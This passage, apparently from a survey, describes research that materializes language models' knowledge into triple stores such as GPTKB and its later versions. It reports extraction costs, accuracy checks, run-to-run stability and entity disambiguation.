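All these tests require someone to think of the questions. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) instead had a model write out its knowledge as triples. They first asked GPT-4o-mini for every fact it could recall about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model then picked out the named people, places and things among the objects of those triples, and the researchers did the same for each one. This process reached MIT in one step and Kyoto in three.

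After ten such rounds, Hu and colleagues had a store called GPTKB with 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. The work took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs. They stopped there, so the total is not a definite measure of how much the model knows. The instructions may also have shaped the result, since they suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for famous subjects and as few as five or ten for obscure ones. About 860,000 entities have exactly ten triples.

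The researchers checked a sample of 1,000 triples by searching the web for each triple's subject and object and having Llama 3.1 70B compare the triple with the results. The results confirmed 31% of the triples, made 61% plausible without stating them, and contradicted 7%. The remaining 1% were implausible. The entities were more reliable, with 74% confirmed as real. The invented ones included fictional characters such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

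On a smaller sample of entities, a web search confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues estimated that a full run with GPT-4o would cost about $825,000.

One count found 37% of GPTKB's subjects in Wikidata, while a separate sample of 2,000 gave about 30%, of which 24% matched a Wikidata name exactly. Some of the missing subjects are on topics that Wikidata covers thinly, such as hobbies and art periods, while others are invented entities, so absence from Wikidata alone does not show that a subject is an error.

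GPTKB's triples also have the one-way structure found in the controlled training experiments. Of its 318,000 triples about spouses, only 8,000 have a matching triple in the other direction. Software can add the missing reverse triples, as in Cold Start, but it would also reverse any false marriage triples. At least one of the published examples has an invented spouse.

### Repeating the extraction

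If a run like this captured all of a model's knowledge, a second run should produce nearly the same store. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this on three topics small enough to repeat: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the companies in Germany's DAX 40 share index. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic, with the same starting entity and random sampling switched off as far as possible.

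The runs were similar in size, with about 1,670 entities each for Babylon, but their contents varied more. Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of names two runs shared by the number that appeared in either, which gave 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the television series and 0.51 for the share index. For two lists of equal length, 0.33 means half the names in each list are also in the other. When they also counted names with nearly the same meaning, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", 58% to 69% of the entities had a match.

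Well-known entities were the most stable. For Babylon, the overlap was 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata and 0.51 for the quarter with the most Wikidata statements. Starting from a different entity or making the sampling more random changed little. A single run therefore captures the core of a topic but only a sample of the obscure material around it. This fits the finding that models encode many rare facts they cannot reliably recall, although Giordano and Razniewski did not check which of the varying triples were true.

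The choice of language mattered much more. Prompts in Turkish produced 412 entities about Babylon, while runs in Italian, German and French were still producing new ones when the researchers stopped them after 96 hours. Three of the six models tested also failed to finish. Llama 4 Scout generated 440,000 entities, many of them off topic or invented, and the German-built model Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to a royal name. The researchers recommend running the extraction several times and keeping what recurs. For their published stores, they kept only triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs.

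### Newer versions of GPTKB

Later versions used stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extracted triples from GPT-4.1 in much the same way. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, which used GPT-5.1 and a changed method. The accuracy figures in the table come from automatic checks of 1,000 triples against web search results.

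| Version | Source model | Triples | Entities | Cost | True (%) | False (%) | Entities in Wikidata (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 31 | 7 | 37 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 75.5 | 19.5 | 43 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 92.8 | 0.5 | 63 |

Earlier versions of GPTKB identified entities only by name, so facts about the city of Munich and the film *Munich* went into one entry. In GPTKB 2.0, each entity has an identifier and a short description. When a new triple mentions a name, software finds the five most similar entries. A model then compares their descriptions with the triple and either picks one, creates a new entity or leaves the match undecided. With names alone, 365 entities appear as eurozone members. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, still more than the actual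 21.

Human checks of GPTKB 2.0 found that 94.5% of 200 triples were true. Of 100 cases where the software had merged two names, 91 were correct, so wrong merges are the main remaining fault in how it handles entities.

Part of the apparent gain in accuracy over GPTKB v1.5 comes from the checking method. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that when the checker did not see the entity's description, the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%, and the share judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. A triple about "Faculty of Law" is hard to verify without a description because the store has 309 entities with that name. The 80.0% is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 75.5% for v1.5.

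Merging names also makes repeated runs more alike. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) extracted facts about Babylon with Llama 3.3 70B, three times with merging and three times without. The number of entities averaged 1,561 without merging (standard deviation 220) and 662 with merging (standard deviation 22). In a sample of 61 merges from several topics, 78% were correct, a lower rate than in GPTKB 2.0, possibly because smaller models made the merging decisions.

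Giordano and colleagues describe the extracted triples as a lower bound on what a model holds, because another prompt may bring out more. The same Gemma model gave 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English. The extracted triples may omit facts that are in the weights, and they may also include false ones. For example, GPT-6-Luna placed the wings of the Transamerica Pyramid near its base, when they are at the top.
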